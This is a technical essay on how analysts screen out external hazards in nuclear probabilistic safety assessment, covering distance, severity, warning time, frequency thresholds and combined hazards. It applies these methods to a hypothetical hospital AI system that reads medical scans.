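The analysts still cannot drop landslides altogether. The data centre may get its power from a line that crosses hills 60 kilometres away, where a landslide could bring down the pylons. If the hospital's spare servers are in a second data centre on the same grid, both could lose power at once. Sites with several reactors can have the same problem, so the IAEA's guide says that analysts there should not drop a hazard that may cut the outside power supply, unless a realistic analysis would show that it adds little to the risk. For the hospital, screening by distance has to cover everything the diagnosis depends on, including the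 pylons.

A safe distance also depends on how the hazard causes damage. In *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium*, Golovchuk and Van Opstal (2018) screened 97 natural and man-made hazards for the country's two nuclear sites, Doel and Tihange. A German volcanic field lies about 125 kilometres from Tihange. The guide they used gives a screening distance of 300 kilometres for volcanic ash and 80 kilometres or less for every other volcanic effect, so they could rule out debris avalanches by distance, but not ash. They still screened out ash because an eruption is unlikely, most of the ash from an earlier one fell near the volcano, and the prevailing wind makes a large deposit at Tihange improbable.

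They may well be right, but the exclusion is a judgement about probability and depends on the wind. Someone who read only the heading it appears under, "Hazards not physically possible at the site", would not know that.

The IAEA's *Consideration of External Hazards in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2018) describes a screening decision with a clearer basis. At a sample American plant, the nearest forest is about 564 metres from the control room. Engineers calculated how much heat a forest fire would put on the buildings and how concentrated the toxic smoke would be at the control room's air intake. They screened out forest fires only after finding that neither would be harmful.

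### Impact

Some hazards can reach a site without having any effect that matters there. The hospital's scans travel through a cable, so even the thickest fog around the data centre cannot delay them. Under the Canadian wording, the analysts could drop fog for this reason. Golovchuk and Van Opstal dropped fog, humidity and airborne swarms on the same grounds at both Belgian sites. Their criterion is looser than the IAEA's, since they ask only whether the hazard's estimated maximum strength stays within what the plant can endure, based on its design or an expert's estimate.

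Fog can still contribute to an accident by making other hazards more frequent. The sample American plant's entry for fog mentions road accidents and aircraft accidents during landing and take-off. In the hospital's case, a lorry driver might hit the data centre's electrical substation in fog, which could also delay the engineer sent to repair it. The analysts can drop fog as a separate entry if their estimate for vehicle accidents includes foggy days.

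The criterion can also fail when damage has no immediate effect. Suppose lightning destroys the controller of the data centre's backup generator while the grid stays up. The model keeps marking scans, and nobody notices the damage. When the grid fails three weeks later, the generator does not start. The IAEA warns about this kind of sequence and asks analysts to consider whether an initiating event could occur while the degraded condition lasts.

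### Severity

Analysts screen out a hazard by severity when engineers have already protected the system against something worse. A system's *design basis* is the set of conditions, including the severity of each hazard, that engineers designed it to withstand. In an example from the IAEA, a plant's design basis includes the failure of a dam far upstream, which would raise the water at the site to 5 metres. Because of the shape of the land, slower floods from heavy rain or melting snow could reach 3 metres at most. Analysts can therefore drop the slower floods if they have no links to other hazards.

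Suppose the hospital's data centre has batteries and a generator designed for a three-day grid failure. The grid company's planned four-hour maintenance shutdowns affect the same equipment in the same way and end much sooner, so the analysts can drop them. They should not use the same argument for a stormy afternoon with twenty power dips of a few seconds each. The dips last only a minute or two in total, but each one operates the switch that moves the servers onto the batteries, and that switch could fail even if the generator works.

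A hazard that can cause more than one kind of damage may need more than one comparison. Golovchuk and Van Opstal compared the impact of hail with that of aircraft and tornado debris, and the weight of hail on the roof with that of snow.

Analysts also need to know how severe the hazard could become. The IAEA's 2018 report excludes summer heat for its sample plant because the highest temperature recorded at a nearby airport was 42°C and the plant's design basis is 49°C. That leaves a comfortable margin of seven degrees, but the record is only the highest temperature so far, and the 2016 guide refers to the maximum possible severity. The 2018 report also warns against dropping a hazard only because the plant conforms to the American regulator's review plan, and says that the design-basis flooding evaluation under one of the regulator's older guides needs reassessment.

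Two hazards that are harmless separately can be serious together. The 2016 guide gives the example of a high wind and a flood that are each negligible for a plant's safety but could be extremely severe in combination. Before analysts screen out a hazard for low severity, they therefore have to check which other hazards are likely to occur with it.

A related criterion lets analysts drop a hazard that is clearly rarer than one in the design basis and could cause no more damage. In the IAEA's example, a rise in lake level and a mass of debris would both affect only a plant's pump house, and the debris is about twenty times rarer. The Belgian version compares the hazard with one that analysts have already dropped. This saves effort, but if analysts later restore the earlier hazard to the list, they need to re-examine the one they dropped by comparison with it.

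### Warning time

Staff can deal with some hazards before any harm occurs. The IAEA describes a plant that takes its cooling water from a pond and uses a nearby lake only to top up the pond. If the lake falls too low, the pond still holds enough water for many days, which gives the operators time to arrange another supply. For the hospital, the owner's decision to close the data centre could be a hazard of this kind. If the contract guarantees six months' notice and the hospital has shown in a rehearsal that it can move the model to another host within two months, the analysts have good grounds for screening out the closure.

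The comparison is between two periods:

time from detection to harm > time needed to respond

The first period starts when somebody detects the hazard, which may be long after it begins. Suppose the scanner's manufacturer sends an update every month, and each one darkens the images by 1% of their original brightness. The model starts to miss small tumours when the images are 10% darker, which takes ten months. Retraining and testing the model takes two months. If the hospital measures brightness every month and raises an alarm at 3%, it has seven months left and can respond in time. If nobody measures brightness, the hospital gets no warning and may first learn of the problem from a patient whose tumour the model missed.

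Golovchuk and Van Opstal include this condition in their criterion, which covers only slow, predictable hazards that the plant monitors and can detect in time. They applied it to hazards such as extreme air temperature, rodent infestation and the growth of organisms in cooling water.

The response must also remain possible during the hazard. In the lake example, the IAEA points out that operators would have time to find other water whatever the conditions in the region. If the hospital planned to borrow radiologists from neighbouring hospitals, it could not rely on that plan in an epidemic, even one that built up over several weeks, because the neighbours would be short of radiologists too.

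### Inclusion

Inclusion avoids studying the same thing twice. A digger, a farmer's plough and a falling tree can all break the cable between the hospital and the data centre. If the network company's records include every break, whatever the cause, the analysts can cover all three under "cable break". The IAEA gives a similar example, where historical water levels at a site already reflect several kinds of flooding. It says a hazard covered this way is "not so much being screened as it is being subsumed in a broader analysis".

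Screening by inclusion can fail when two hazards with the same name damage different equipment. Suppose the hospital's analysts include a burst water main in the street under "flood". Their flood study assumes that the river rises over a day and reaches the ground floor, where the servers are. A burst main would fill the basement within minutes and submerge the backup generator. The flood study covers neither the generator nor the lack of warning, so the analysts need to widen it or analyze the burst main separately.

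In 2019, the Nuclear Energy Agency noted that the most recent American licensing applications based on risk calculations did not use inclusion as the only reason to drop a hazard. Applicants used it to identify which hazards belonged to a broader class. They probably avoided relying on it alone because inclusion doesn't show that a hazard is harmless, only that someone is studying it under another name. If analysts later drop the broader hazard, or study it without considering the relevant kind of damage, nobody will have assessed the included hazard.

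The sample plant in the IAEA report shows how a reader might have to follow a claim of inclusion from one table entry to another, and then to a separate document. The table lists toxic gas as included in transport accidents, industrial accidents and chemical releases on the site. The entry for chemical releases is also marked as included, with a reference to the plant's updated safety report. This is acceptable if the safety report covers the effects of the gas on people in the control room, but someone has to check that it does.

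Golovchuk and Van Opstal apply inclusion last, after the other qualitative criteria and the numerical ones. They place underwater debris, drought, river ice, jellyfish and ship collisions under "loss of main heat sink", because each affects safety only through the loss of cooling water. This use of inclusion is easier to trust than most, because loss of the main heat sink is one of only four families of hazards they kept for further study, along with earthquakes, external floods and loss of outside power.

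### Checking the claim on site

Under the American standard, any one of these reasons can be enough to exclude a hazard, so a single wrong assumption can lead analysts to exclude a hazard they should have kept. For example, "Landslides cannot stop the hospital's scans" depends on the assumption that no power line crosses unstable ground, and "The hospital would notice darker images in time" depends on somebody measuring them. Analysts can check an exclusion much more easily if they write it as a claim like these and list its assumptions beside it.

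The standard requires analysts to screen hazards against a defined set of criteria, which makes it harder to invent a reason to exclude a hazard they would prefer not to study. It also requires a walkdown and a written basis, which make the reasons they do give easier to check.

The IAEA recommends that the walkdown of an existing plant concentrate on what has changed since the plant was licensed. Inspectors look for new airports and highways, and find out what hazardous cargo travels on the roads. They check the chemicals stored on site and the state of the flood barriers. They also look at new workshops and portable offices inside the fence, because a tornado could throw debris from them at the safety buildings.

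Inspectors also check the equipment that an exclusion relies on. The IAEA guide calls for confirmation that engineers have installed and maintained it well enough to justify the credit the analysis gives it, because detailed studies of fires, floods and earthquakes have shown that conditions in a plant do not always match its documents. Analysts therefore cannot fully confirm exclusions for a plant that has not yet been built.

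The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) gives voluntary guidance on documenting why an initiating event was screened out. It says the technical basis should account for uncertainties in design and operation, and should be recorded along with the assumptions, uncertainties and limitations of the analysis. The guide also calls for an independent review, and for corrective action when an earlier assumption changes or proves wrong.

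### A walkdown for software

None of these nuclear documents explains how to inspect an AI system, so the hospital would have to devise its own equivalent. The purpose would be the same, to compare the system that is running with the documents the analysts relied on. Its staff could:

- follow one scan from the scanner to the radiologist's screen and write down every computer and company that handles it, since the diagram may omit, for example, an outside service that converts image files
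- compare the digital fingerprint of the model file in use, a short code calculated from its contents, with that of the version the analysts studied
- read the current settings from the scanner and the servers instead of taking them from a manual
- send darkened test images through the system and see whether an alarm reaches somebody who knows what to do
- disconnect the main network link at a quiet hour, with radiologists ready to read unmarked scans, and time the switch to the backup

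These checks would find many differences between the documents and the system, but not every kind of image that the model will misread. An engineer can measure a flood barrier's height and work out how much water it will hold back, but a model file can't be measured in a similar way. Passing a test with darker images is therefore weak evidence that the model will read blurred ones correctly. Where another company controls the equipment and cannot supply good evidence, the hospital should keep the hazard on its list.

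### Changes that should reopen a decision

Each change affects only some of the exclusions. The following examples are invented, but they cover the changes most likely to matter.

| Change | Hazard the analysts had dropped | Assumption that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Small variations in image contrast | The model reads images correctly across the tested range |
| A new data source, such as scans from an outside clinic | Scans under the wrong patient's name | Every scan passes through the hospital's identity check |
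| A new host | Landslides | The building and its power lines are far from steep ground |
| A new neighbour, such as a fuel depot next to the data centre | Industrial explosions | No industrial site is close enough to cause damage |

A new model version should reopen the most exclusions, because any claim about what the model tolerates is based on tests of the old version. The new version could find more tumours overall and still do worse on dark images, so the hospital would need to repeat the tests that supported each exclusion even if average accuracy had improved.

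The hospital also needs a way to learn about the changes. Its own managers will know about a new clinic, and its contracts can require the model's developer and the data centre to give notice before they change anything. Nobody has a duty to tell the hospital about a fuel depot near the data centre, 200 kilometres away, so someone has to check the planning notices there at regular intervals. The record of the exclusion should name that person and give the date of the next check.

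## Screening by frequency and consequence

Many hazards survive the qualitative criteria. The river can reach the hospital's data centre, nothing else on the list covers the damage it would do, and it could rise overnight. Analysts can still drop a hazard like this if it adds very little to the total risk. They test for this with an inequality:

hazard frequency × conditional probability of loss < threshold

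The left side is the frequency of the loss. A hazard can pass because it is rare, because the system nearly always withstands it, or because of a combination of the two. If a flood comes once in 10,000 years and one such flood in 100 would damage a reactor's core, the product is one in a million per year, or 10⁻⁶.

Most hazards vary in strength or can strike in several places, so analysts often have to add up several products. IAEA's *SSG-3 (Rev. 1)*, a 2024 safety guide, describes this calculation for hazards inside a nuclear plant, such as fire. Analysts multiply the frequency of fire in each area by the conditional probability that a fire there damages the core, then add the results. They take the conditional probabilities from an existing model of the plant, adjusted with pessimistic assumptions about what the fire would destroy.

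### The American criteria

NRC's *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, a regulatory guide from 2020, recognises three grounds for dropping a hazard. One is that the hazard meets the criteria in the regulator's own review plan. The other two are numerical, and both need a demonstrably conservative analysis:

- The hazard in the plant's design basis has a mean frequency below 10⁻⁵ a year, and the conditional probability of core damage, given that hazard, is below 0.1.
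- The core damage frequency from the hazard is below 10⁻⁶ a year.

The numerical tests agree at their limits, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶. (The Nuclear Energy Agency's survey gives the 0.1 as a figure "per year", which confuses probability with frequency, a mistake the NRC's glossary warns about.) But the test with two conditions examines the hazard at only one severity. A flood above the design level is rarer but could make core damage almost certain, while a flood below it is more common and, according to the IAEA's 2018 report, could cut outside power for days while hampering the operators. This weakness has probably mattered little, because the IAEA found that analysts have rarely used the test and have relied heavily on the core damage frequency instead.

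A *demonstrably conservative* analysis is slightly less pessimistic than a bounding one. The IAEA's example is a lorry full of explosives passing a plant. A bounding analysis could assume the largest such lorry on any American highway, which carries about 32,000 litres. For a demonstrably conservative analysis, the analyst could survey the nearby road, find that its lorries carry 15,000 to 28,000 litres, and assume 28,000.

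Analysts do only as much of the calculation as they need. To screen aircraft crashes into a nuclear plant, they might start with the crash frequency and assume that every crash damages the core. If that frequency is about 10⁻⁷ a year, they can stop. Otherwise they work out which buildings would fail, then leave out failures that would not lead to core damage, such as the loss of a diesel generator while the grid is working. They rarely need a full model of the accident.

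They can also use the inequality backwards when a number is missing. The IAEA's sample plant is about two kilometres from the centre of an air route whose traffic the report treats as unknown. Its analysts used this formula:

crashes into the plant a year = crash rate per mile × flights a year × plant's effective area ÷ width of the route

The crash rate is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, the effective area is 0.05 square miles and the route is 9.2 miles wide. With a limit of 10⁻⁷ crashes a year, the route could carry about 46,000 flights a year. The largest commercial airport nearby is expected to have only about 40,000 take-offs and landings in 2030, so the analysts dropped the hazard. The method is useful, but the airport's traffic is a weak guide to the route's traffic, because aircraft can fly along the route without using that airport.

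### Two kinds of threshold

The Nuclear Energy Agency's survey lists numerical limits from several countries in one table, although the limits serve different purposes. A screening threshold is the level below which analysts may leave out a contribution to risk.

| Country or body | What analysts compare | Screening threshold |
|---|---|---|
| United States, main standard | Core damage frequency from the hazard | 10⁻⁶ a year |
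| United States, alternative test | Frequency of the design-basis hazard, if the conditional probability is below 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ a year |
| United States, an older report for the NRC | Core damage frequency | 10⁻⁷ a year |
| Canada, existing reactors | Frequency of a large release of radioactive material | 10⁻⁷ a year |
| Switzerland | Core or fuel damage frequency | 10⁻⁹ a year |
| ASAMPSA_E | Fuel damage frequency | 10⁻⁷ a year, or 1% of the plant's overall figure if that is lower |

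A design-basis value tells engineers how severe a hazard the plant must withstand.

| Country or body | Hazard | Design-basis frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Western European regulators | Every design-basis event | No higher than 10⁻⁴ a year |
| Germany | Earthquake | 10⁻⁵ a year |
| Germany | Flood | 10⁻⁴ a year |
| Germany | Wind and snow | Roughly 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ a year |
| Finland | External events in general | 10⁻⁵ a year, with 10⁻⁴ allowed in some cases |
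| Russia | Natural hazards | 10⁻⁴ a year |
| Russia | Hazards caused by people | 10⁻⁶ a year |

Mistaking the German flood value for a screening threshold could be dangerous, because an analyst would then drop a flood that comes once in 20,000 years. If that flood were certain to damage the core, it would add 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency, 50 times the American limit.

The screening thresholds are hard to compare. The Swiss limit is a thousandth of the main American one. The Canadian limit applies to large releases, which are rarer than core damage because the plant's containment must also fail. Some documents specify a mean, others specify a median, and many specify neither.

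The Nuclear Energy Agency also found that many documents give a number without explaining the reason for it. An IAEA guide lets analysts drop certain linked hazards if they contribute less than 10% of a plant's baseline for large early releases, but the agency notes that the guide gives no technical basis for the 10%. Without one, neither an engineer with a new type of reactor nor a hospital can tell whether the number makes sense for their case.

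Guidelines for American dams, which the agency also surveyed, have a clearer link to harm. They suggest that the case for further work weakens once a dam's expected deaths fall below 0.001 a year. That threshold equals one failure in 10,000 years for a dam whose failure would kill ten people, and one in a million years for a dam whose failure would kill a thousand. The guidelines describe their thresholds as broad advice, so that decision makers can weigh the facts of each site.

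### Limits that depend on the baseline

The thresholds so far are mostly *absolute*, meaning the same for every plant. A *relative* threshold is a share of the plant's own baseline risk, often 1%. The NRC's guide combines the two, starting from a threshold of 10⁻⁶ a year but adjusting it to the baseline for new designs with substantially lower risk, such as those whose core damage frequency from internal events is below 10⁻⁶ a year.

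Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Other External Hazards*, object to the effects of this adjustment. They work for Westinghouse, which makes the AP1000, one of the reactors concerned. They infer the reason for the original limit from another NRC guide, which treats 10⁻⁴ a year as the highest total core damage frequency at which a plant can use certain risk-based procedures. The original limit of 10⁻⁶ a year is 1% of that. Applying the same 1% to a new plant with a baseline of 10⁻⁶ a year would give a limit of 10⁻⁸, and the AP1000's internal-events figure of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ would give about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

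They object that a safer plant has to analyse rarer hazards. A new reactor faces no more danger from the sky than an old one, but its analysts may have to study events that the old plant's analysts could dismiss. The estimates also become less reliable, because the frequencies are far lower than any in the historical record. They report similar trouble with solar storms and volcanic super-eruptions.

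### The meteorite calculation

Meteorites are their most detailed example. The calculation starts with a formula for the number of impacts a year, anywhere on Earth, by objects more than L kilometres wide:

impacts a year = 1.8368 × 10⁻⁶ × L⁻²·³⁵⁴

Fiely and colleagues divide the objects into 17 size classes. For objects 25 to 50 metres wide, the formula gives 0.00873 impacts a year, or about one every 115 years. They assume that an air blast of 100 miles an hour is enough to damage a plant. According to an online impact simulator, the blast from an object in this class still reaches that speed 24 kilometres away.

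A circle with that radius covers about 1,800 square kilometres, or 3.5 millionths of the Earth's surface. Multiplying that share by 0.00873 gives 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ damaging impacts a year at any one plant. The table shows this class and three others.

| Width of object | Impacts a year anywhere on Earth | Radius of damage | Damaging impacts a year at one plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 metres | 1.5 | 1 km | 9.25 × 10⁻⁹ |
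| 25 to 50 metres | 8.73 × 10⁻³ | 24 km | 3.10 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 to 200 metres | 3.34 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 km | 5.14 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Over 1.5 kilometres | 7.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,350 km | 7.94 × 10⁻⁹ |

Fiely and colleagues give a total of 6.15 × 10⁻⁸ a year for all the classes, although the individual figures add up to about 6.6 × 10⁻⁸. Both totals are less than a tenth of the 10⁻⁶ limit for an older plant, so it can screen out meteorites, but a new plant with a limit of 10⁻⁸ cannot, because both are more than six times that limit.

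The result depends on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The calculation assumes that every plant inside the damage radius suffers core damage, a conditional probability of 1. Fiely and colleagues accept that new plants can probably withstand winds above 100 miles an hour, but they expect that further work would still be needed even with more accurate wind speeds.

An object more than 1.5 kilometres wide, however, could cause a global catastrophe, so counting only the area within a circle around the impact may underestimate the risk. If every such impact damaged the plant, this class alone would contribute 7.07 × 10⁻⁷ a year, about 70 times the limit, and no change to the plant would reduce it.

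### Three proposed remedies

One proposal would base the 1% on the risk from all hazards. The AP1000's published core damage frequencies are 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year for internal events, 2 × 10⁻⁷ for flood, 7 × 10⁻⁷ for fire and 9 × 10⁻⁷ for earthquakes, which add up to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. That would raise the limit to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. This seems sensible and fits the IAEA's advice that numerical criteria should correlate with the overall core damage frequency. However, the calculated meteorite total would still be three times the limit.

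Fiely and colleagues also propose less work on hazards that would destroy the plant regardless of its design, since more precise frequencies would not improve the design. They add that people nearby would be in more danger from the impact than from the reactor. This is convincing for an object that devastates a region, but less so for the 25-to-50-metre class, which makes up about half the total. Many people 20 kilometres from the impact could survive a 100-mile-an-hour blast, and a reactor accident would then put them in further danger.

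Their remaining proposal is to exclude any part of a hazard that would devastate a continent or the whole Earth, such as meteorites wider than 1.5 kilometres. They think current rules may already allow this, but want the guidance to make it explicit. The Nuclear Energy Agency similarly argues that including events at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ a year could be inconsistent, because plant risk assessments leave out wars and pandemics, which recur every few decades or centuries. But leaving out wars and pandemics doesn't justify leaving out other events, and a pandemic that keeps operators at home might be worth adding.

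Fiely and colleagues acknowledge that excluding the largest meteorites would still leave a total of more than 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year. If analysts also showed that only one in ten plants inside the damage radius would suffer core damage, the total would fall to between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the limit. If the largest meteorites stayed in the calculation and still destroyed every plant within their radius, the total would be between 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, slightly above the limit.

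### The case for relative limits

The AP1000's figures provide the best argument for relative limits. Earthquakes, fire, flood and internal events each contribute less than 10⁻⁶ a year, so under a fixed limit of 10⁻⁶, analysts could in principle drop all of them and report that the plant has no risk. In practice they model the main hazard groups in detail, but they could still drop a less familiar hazard that contributed 9 × 10⁻⁷ a year, even though it was more than twice as large as the internal-events risk.

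In *The Regulatory Treatment of Low Frequency External Events*, Grabaskas, Chen and Denning (2022) used a simplified earthquake analysis of an advanced reactor to examine other benefits and drawbacks of studying rare hazards in detail. They found that such study can identify the equipment that matters most and justify relaxing requirements that were stricter than necessary. However, as earthquakes become rarer and stronger, the conditional probability that the plant's systems fail, given an earthquake, approaches 1. The accident frequency then nearly equals the earthquake frequency, which is the most uncertain number in the calculation. Designers may face new requirements for a large amount of equipment because of events that would directly harm the public far more than the reactor would.

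They explored a way to rely less on those uncertain frequencies. Analysts take an earthquake stronger than the design-basis one, usually 1.67 times as strong, and check with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is at most 5%. They can test the plant's safety margin this way without knowing how often the most extreme earthquakes occur. The test doesn't measure how much those earthquakes add to the total risk, so it complements the inequality but cannot fully replace it.

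On balance, a relative limit seems right wherever a better design could reduce the loss. For a hazard that no design could withstand, analysts could make one pessimistic estimate and report it in the total, where readers would see it, without spending months refining it. The meteorite estimate would add about 3% to the AP1000's published total.

### How dropped hazards add up

A limit on each hazard does not limit all of them together. Suppose a plant's analysts drop forty hazards, each at 0.99% of the baseline. Every decision follows the 1% rule, but together the forty hazards come to 39.6% of the baseline, and none of it appears in the results. In general:

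largest possible omission = number of hazards dropped × threshold

EPRI's list has 68 external hazards, enough for the omitted risk to reach 68% of the baseline in the worst case. The true omission is usually much smaller, because most dropped hazards are far below the limit and their estimates are often pessimistic. But analysts can only know how much smaller if they have recorded the estimates and added them up.

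Analysts can make the problem worse by dividing a hazard into smaller parts. Of the 17 meteorite classes, 16 are each below 10⁻⁸ a year. Only the 25-to-50-metre class is above that, and an analyst could split it into four parts of about 8 × 10⁻⁹ each. Meteorites would then be screened out entirely, even though the risk had not changed. The IAEA recommends subclasses so that analysts don't drop a rare but severe form of a hazard along with its harmless forms. But it also warns them to check that the division does not screen out the whole hazard or seriously understate its risk.

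The simplest safeguard is to keep the risk estimates for hazards that analysts screen out. For fires inside a plant, the NRC requires analysts to add the contributions of areas they screened out by calculation back into the total fire risk. The IAEA has a similar rule for internal hazards that analysts assessed with pessimistic estimates. Analysts could do the same for external hazards, and could also limit the sum, for example to 5% of the baseline risk. If the sum exceeded that limit, they would restore the largest hazards first.

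Adding up the screened-out hazards only works for those with a numerical estimate. A hazard screened out because it is far enough away or gives enough warning adds nothing to the sum, even if that judgement is wrong.

### What a hospital would need

Reactor analysts start with most of the inputs for the inequality: core damage as a defined loss, a calculated baseline, a plant model that gives conditional probabilities, and limits that a regulator recognises. The hospital would have to supply all of these itself.

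The hospital's choice of loss makes a large difference to which hazards it can drop. An *outage* could mean an hour in which no marked scans reach the radiologists, and a *misdiagnosis episode* could mean an occurrence of a hazard that leads to at least one wrong diagnosis. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary faults cause two outages and one misdiagnosis episode a year, and the hospital sets its limits at 1% of those figures. If it has chosen outages, it can drop a hazard that causes fewer than 0.02 of them a year. If it has chosen misdiagnosis episodes, the limit is 0.01 a year.

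| Hazard | Times a year | Probability of an outage | Outages a year | Probability of a misdiagnosis episode | Misdiagnosis episodes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid failure at the data centre | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 (retained) | 0.001 | 0.002 (dropped) |
| Cable break | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 (retained) | 0.01 | 0.005 (dropped) |
| Scanner update | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 (dropped) | 0.63 | 0.63 (retained) |
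| River flood | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 (dropped) | 0.02 | 0.00002 (dropped) |

If the hospital chooses outages, it studies the power supply and the cable and drops the scanner update. If it chooses misdiagnosis episodes, it keeps only the scanner update. The hospital is concerned about wrong or late diagnoses, and an outage is only one possible cause. It may still be tempted to choose outages because the data centre already measures them, while a wrong diagnosis can take months to discover. Late diagnoses would need their own column, and the hospital might then have to study the cable too.

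### Conditional probabilities for a model

The 0.63 for the scanner update comes from a calculation that has no close equivalent for a flood. Suppose the darker images lead to a wrong diagnosis in one scan out of every 1,000, and the hospital handles 1,000 scans before anybody notices. If the errors are independent:

probability of at least one wrong diagnosis = 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A small error rate per scan can therefore become a large conditional probability for the hazard. If the hospital checked brightness often enough to catch the change after five scans, the probability would fall to about 0.005. The hospital could then screen out the update, provided it kept the check in place.

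Testing can measure the error rate, but only with a very large sample. The rate must be no more than about one in 100,000 to keep the chance of an error over 1,000 scans below 0.01. To show this with 95% confidence, the hospital would need roughly 300,000 error-free test scans. Catching the change early is much easier than proving that the model tolerates it.

The calculation also obscures how many patients could be harmed. With 5,000 scans instead of 1,000, the probability of at least one wrong diagnosis rises from 0.63 to more than 0.99, while the expected number of wrong diagnoses rises from one to five. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, it would barely change if the expected number rose from five to fifty. Since one faulty update can affect every scan, the hospital would do better to replace the conditional probability with the expected number of wrong diagnoses per update, and to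 set its baseline and limit in the same unit.

### A changing baseline and no accepted limit

Each new version of the model may change the baseline. Suppose a better version cuts ordinary misdiagnosis episodes from 1 a year to 0.4. The 1% limit then falls from 0.01 episodes a year to 0.004, and the hospital has to study the cable break, which causes 0.005 episodes a year, even though the cable is no worse. This is Westinghouse's complaint on a small scale, although here the extra work could be worthwhile because the hospital can install a second cable.

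A relative limit is more troubling when the baseline is poor, because it allows larger hazards to be dropped. Under a 1% limit, a hospital with 20 misdiagnosis episodes a year could drop a hazard that causes almost 0.2 a year. ASAMPSA_E avoids this by using 1% of the baseline only when that is stricter than its fixed limit. The hospital could do the same, but it would need to set a fixed limit.

No generally accepted limit of this kind exists for an AI system that reads scans. The reactor thresholds are not a substitute, because they concern a different loss. Under a limit of 10⁻⁶ outages a year, the hospital would have to keep all four hazards, including a flood that comes once in 1,000 years. The hospital's managers could set their own limit, ideally with radiologists and patients, and record the reason for it.

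Until they agree on one, the products are still useful for ranking the hazards. The scanner update causes more than 100 times as many misdiagnosis episodes as the cable break, so it would stay at the top even if one of the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten. The cable break and the grid failure differ by a factor of only 2.5, so the hospital should not rely much on their order.

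## Grouping hazards, combining them and setting upper limits

After screening, analysts may still have more hazards than they can study in depth, and some of those hazards can occur together. Fifty hazards would need fifty detailed analyses, and many more if analysts considered every combination at every severity. To keep the work manageable, analysts use one hazard to represent several similar ones, drop most combinations, and set an upper limit on the severity of the events they consider.

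### One hazard for a whole group

The Nuclear Energy Agency found that analysts group hazards by type of facility, frequency, impact on the facility or consequences. Grouping by impact probably saves the most work. Lightning, a fallen pylon and a grid operator's mistake all leave the hospital's data centre without outside power, and in each case its batteries and generator have to supply it instead. Analysts can study one *bounding hazard* that is at least as bad as the others and apply the result to the whole group.

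A bounding hazard can stand for its group only if it is at least as severe as every other member for every function that any of them affects. Suppose the analysts use a three-day grid failure to represent a storm that cuts the power for one day. The grid failure is worse for the generator, which needs three times as much fuel. But the storm also breaks the cable to the hospital, which a grid failure leaves intact. The analysts should either add a broken cable to the bounding hazard or study the storm separately.

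Analysts can make the same mistake by looking at only one kind of loss. EPRI warns that screening thresholds based on core damage may under-represent hazards with other consequences, such as damage to spent fuel. A bounding hazard that is worst for the reactor core could be mild for the pool where spent fuel cools.

In *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards*, Choi, Itoi and colleagues (2026) propose a common procedure for Japanese nuclear plants. They treat debris thrown by a tornado as an upper limit on the effects of hail, and sort 25 hazards into 16 groups. One group contains four threats to the outside power supply, including construction work that damages an underground cable. Another, "biological hazards", contains birds or insects that disable the ventilation and rats or moles that damage cables. These two kinds of hazard are grouped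 by their shared origin but have different effects, so a study of the damage could not use one to represent the other.

Analysts also have to give the bounding hazard the combined frequency of the whole group. If lightning cuts the power 0.5 times a year, fallen pylons 0.3 times and operator mistakes 0.2 times, analysts should assume one long failure a year. This overstates the risk, because most real failures would be short. If the group then exceeds the screening threshold, analysts can split it and study its members more realistically.

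Bounding is harder to apply to an AI model, because a larger disturbance doesn't always do more harm. If a scanner update made the images 40% darker, a radiographer would probably notice at once and stop using the model. A 10% change could go unnoticed for months while the model missed small tumours, so the smaller change would be worse. An analysis of darker images also can't cover blurred ones unless tests show that the model handles blur at least as well as it handles darkening.

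### How hazards combine

Two working groups of the Nuclear Energy Agency divide combined hazards into three types (Röwekamp, Nakoski and colleagues, 2022, *Consideration of Combined Hazards Within PSA*). The nuclear examples in the table come from *Development of a probabilistic risk assessment method for combined hazards* (Choi, Nishida and colleagues, 2024).

| Relationship | Nuclear example | Hospital example |
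|---|---|---|
| One hazard causes another | An earthquake sets off a tsunami | A flood washes away the network cable |
| Several hazards share a cause | A typhoon brings heavy rain and strong wind | A storm cuts both the power and the cable |
| Independent hazards coincide | An earthquake and a tornado | A scanner update arrives during an epidemic |

Some pairs, such as high temperatures and snow, exclude each other, and analysts can drop them immediately.

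Hazards can combine without striking at the same moment. Taekema and Brinkman (2019), in *Assessing Combinations of Hazards in a Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, describe a combination as a hazard that occurs before the plant has recovered from an earlier one. For independent hazards, they estimate its frequency as follows, where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year:

frequency of A followed by B = frequency of A × frequency of B × hours to recover from A ÷ 8,760

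Suppose lightning destroys the data centre's generator controller once in 20 years, a replacement takes three weeks (504 hours), and the grid fails twice a year. The grid would then fail during a replacement 0.05 × 2 × 504 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.006 times a year, or about once in 170 years. If the replacement took nine weeks, the frequency would triple. Keeping a spare controller could therefore reduce the risk as much as better lightning protection.

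If the hazards are related, analysts have to replace the last part of the formula with the probability of B given that A has occurred. This probability is higher than it would be if the hazards were independent, and it is usually harder to estimate. But a combination can never be more frequent than the rarest hazard in it, so analysts can set an upper limit even when they know little about how the hazards are related.

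### Screening thousands of combinations

A set of *n* hazards contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) ÷ 6 triples, so fifty hazards give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If each took an hour to assess, one analyst would need about 30 working weeks for the pairs and about ten years for the triples. The number of pairs roughly doubles if the order matters, as it does when a flood can damage a cable but a broken cable can't cause a flood.

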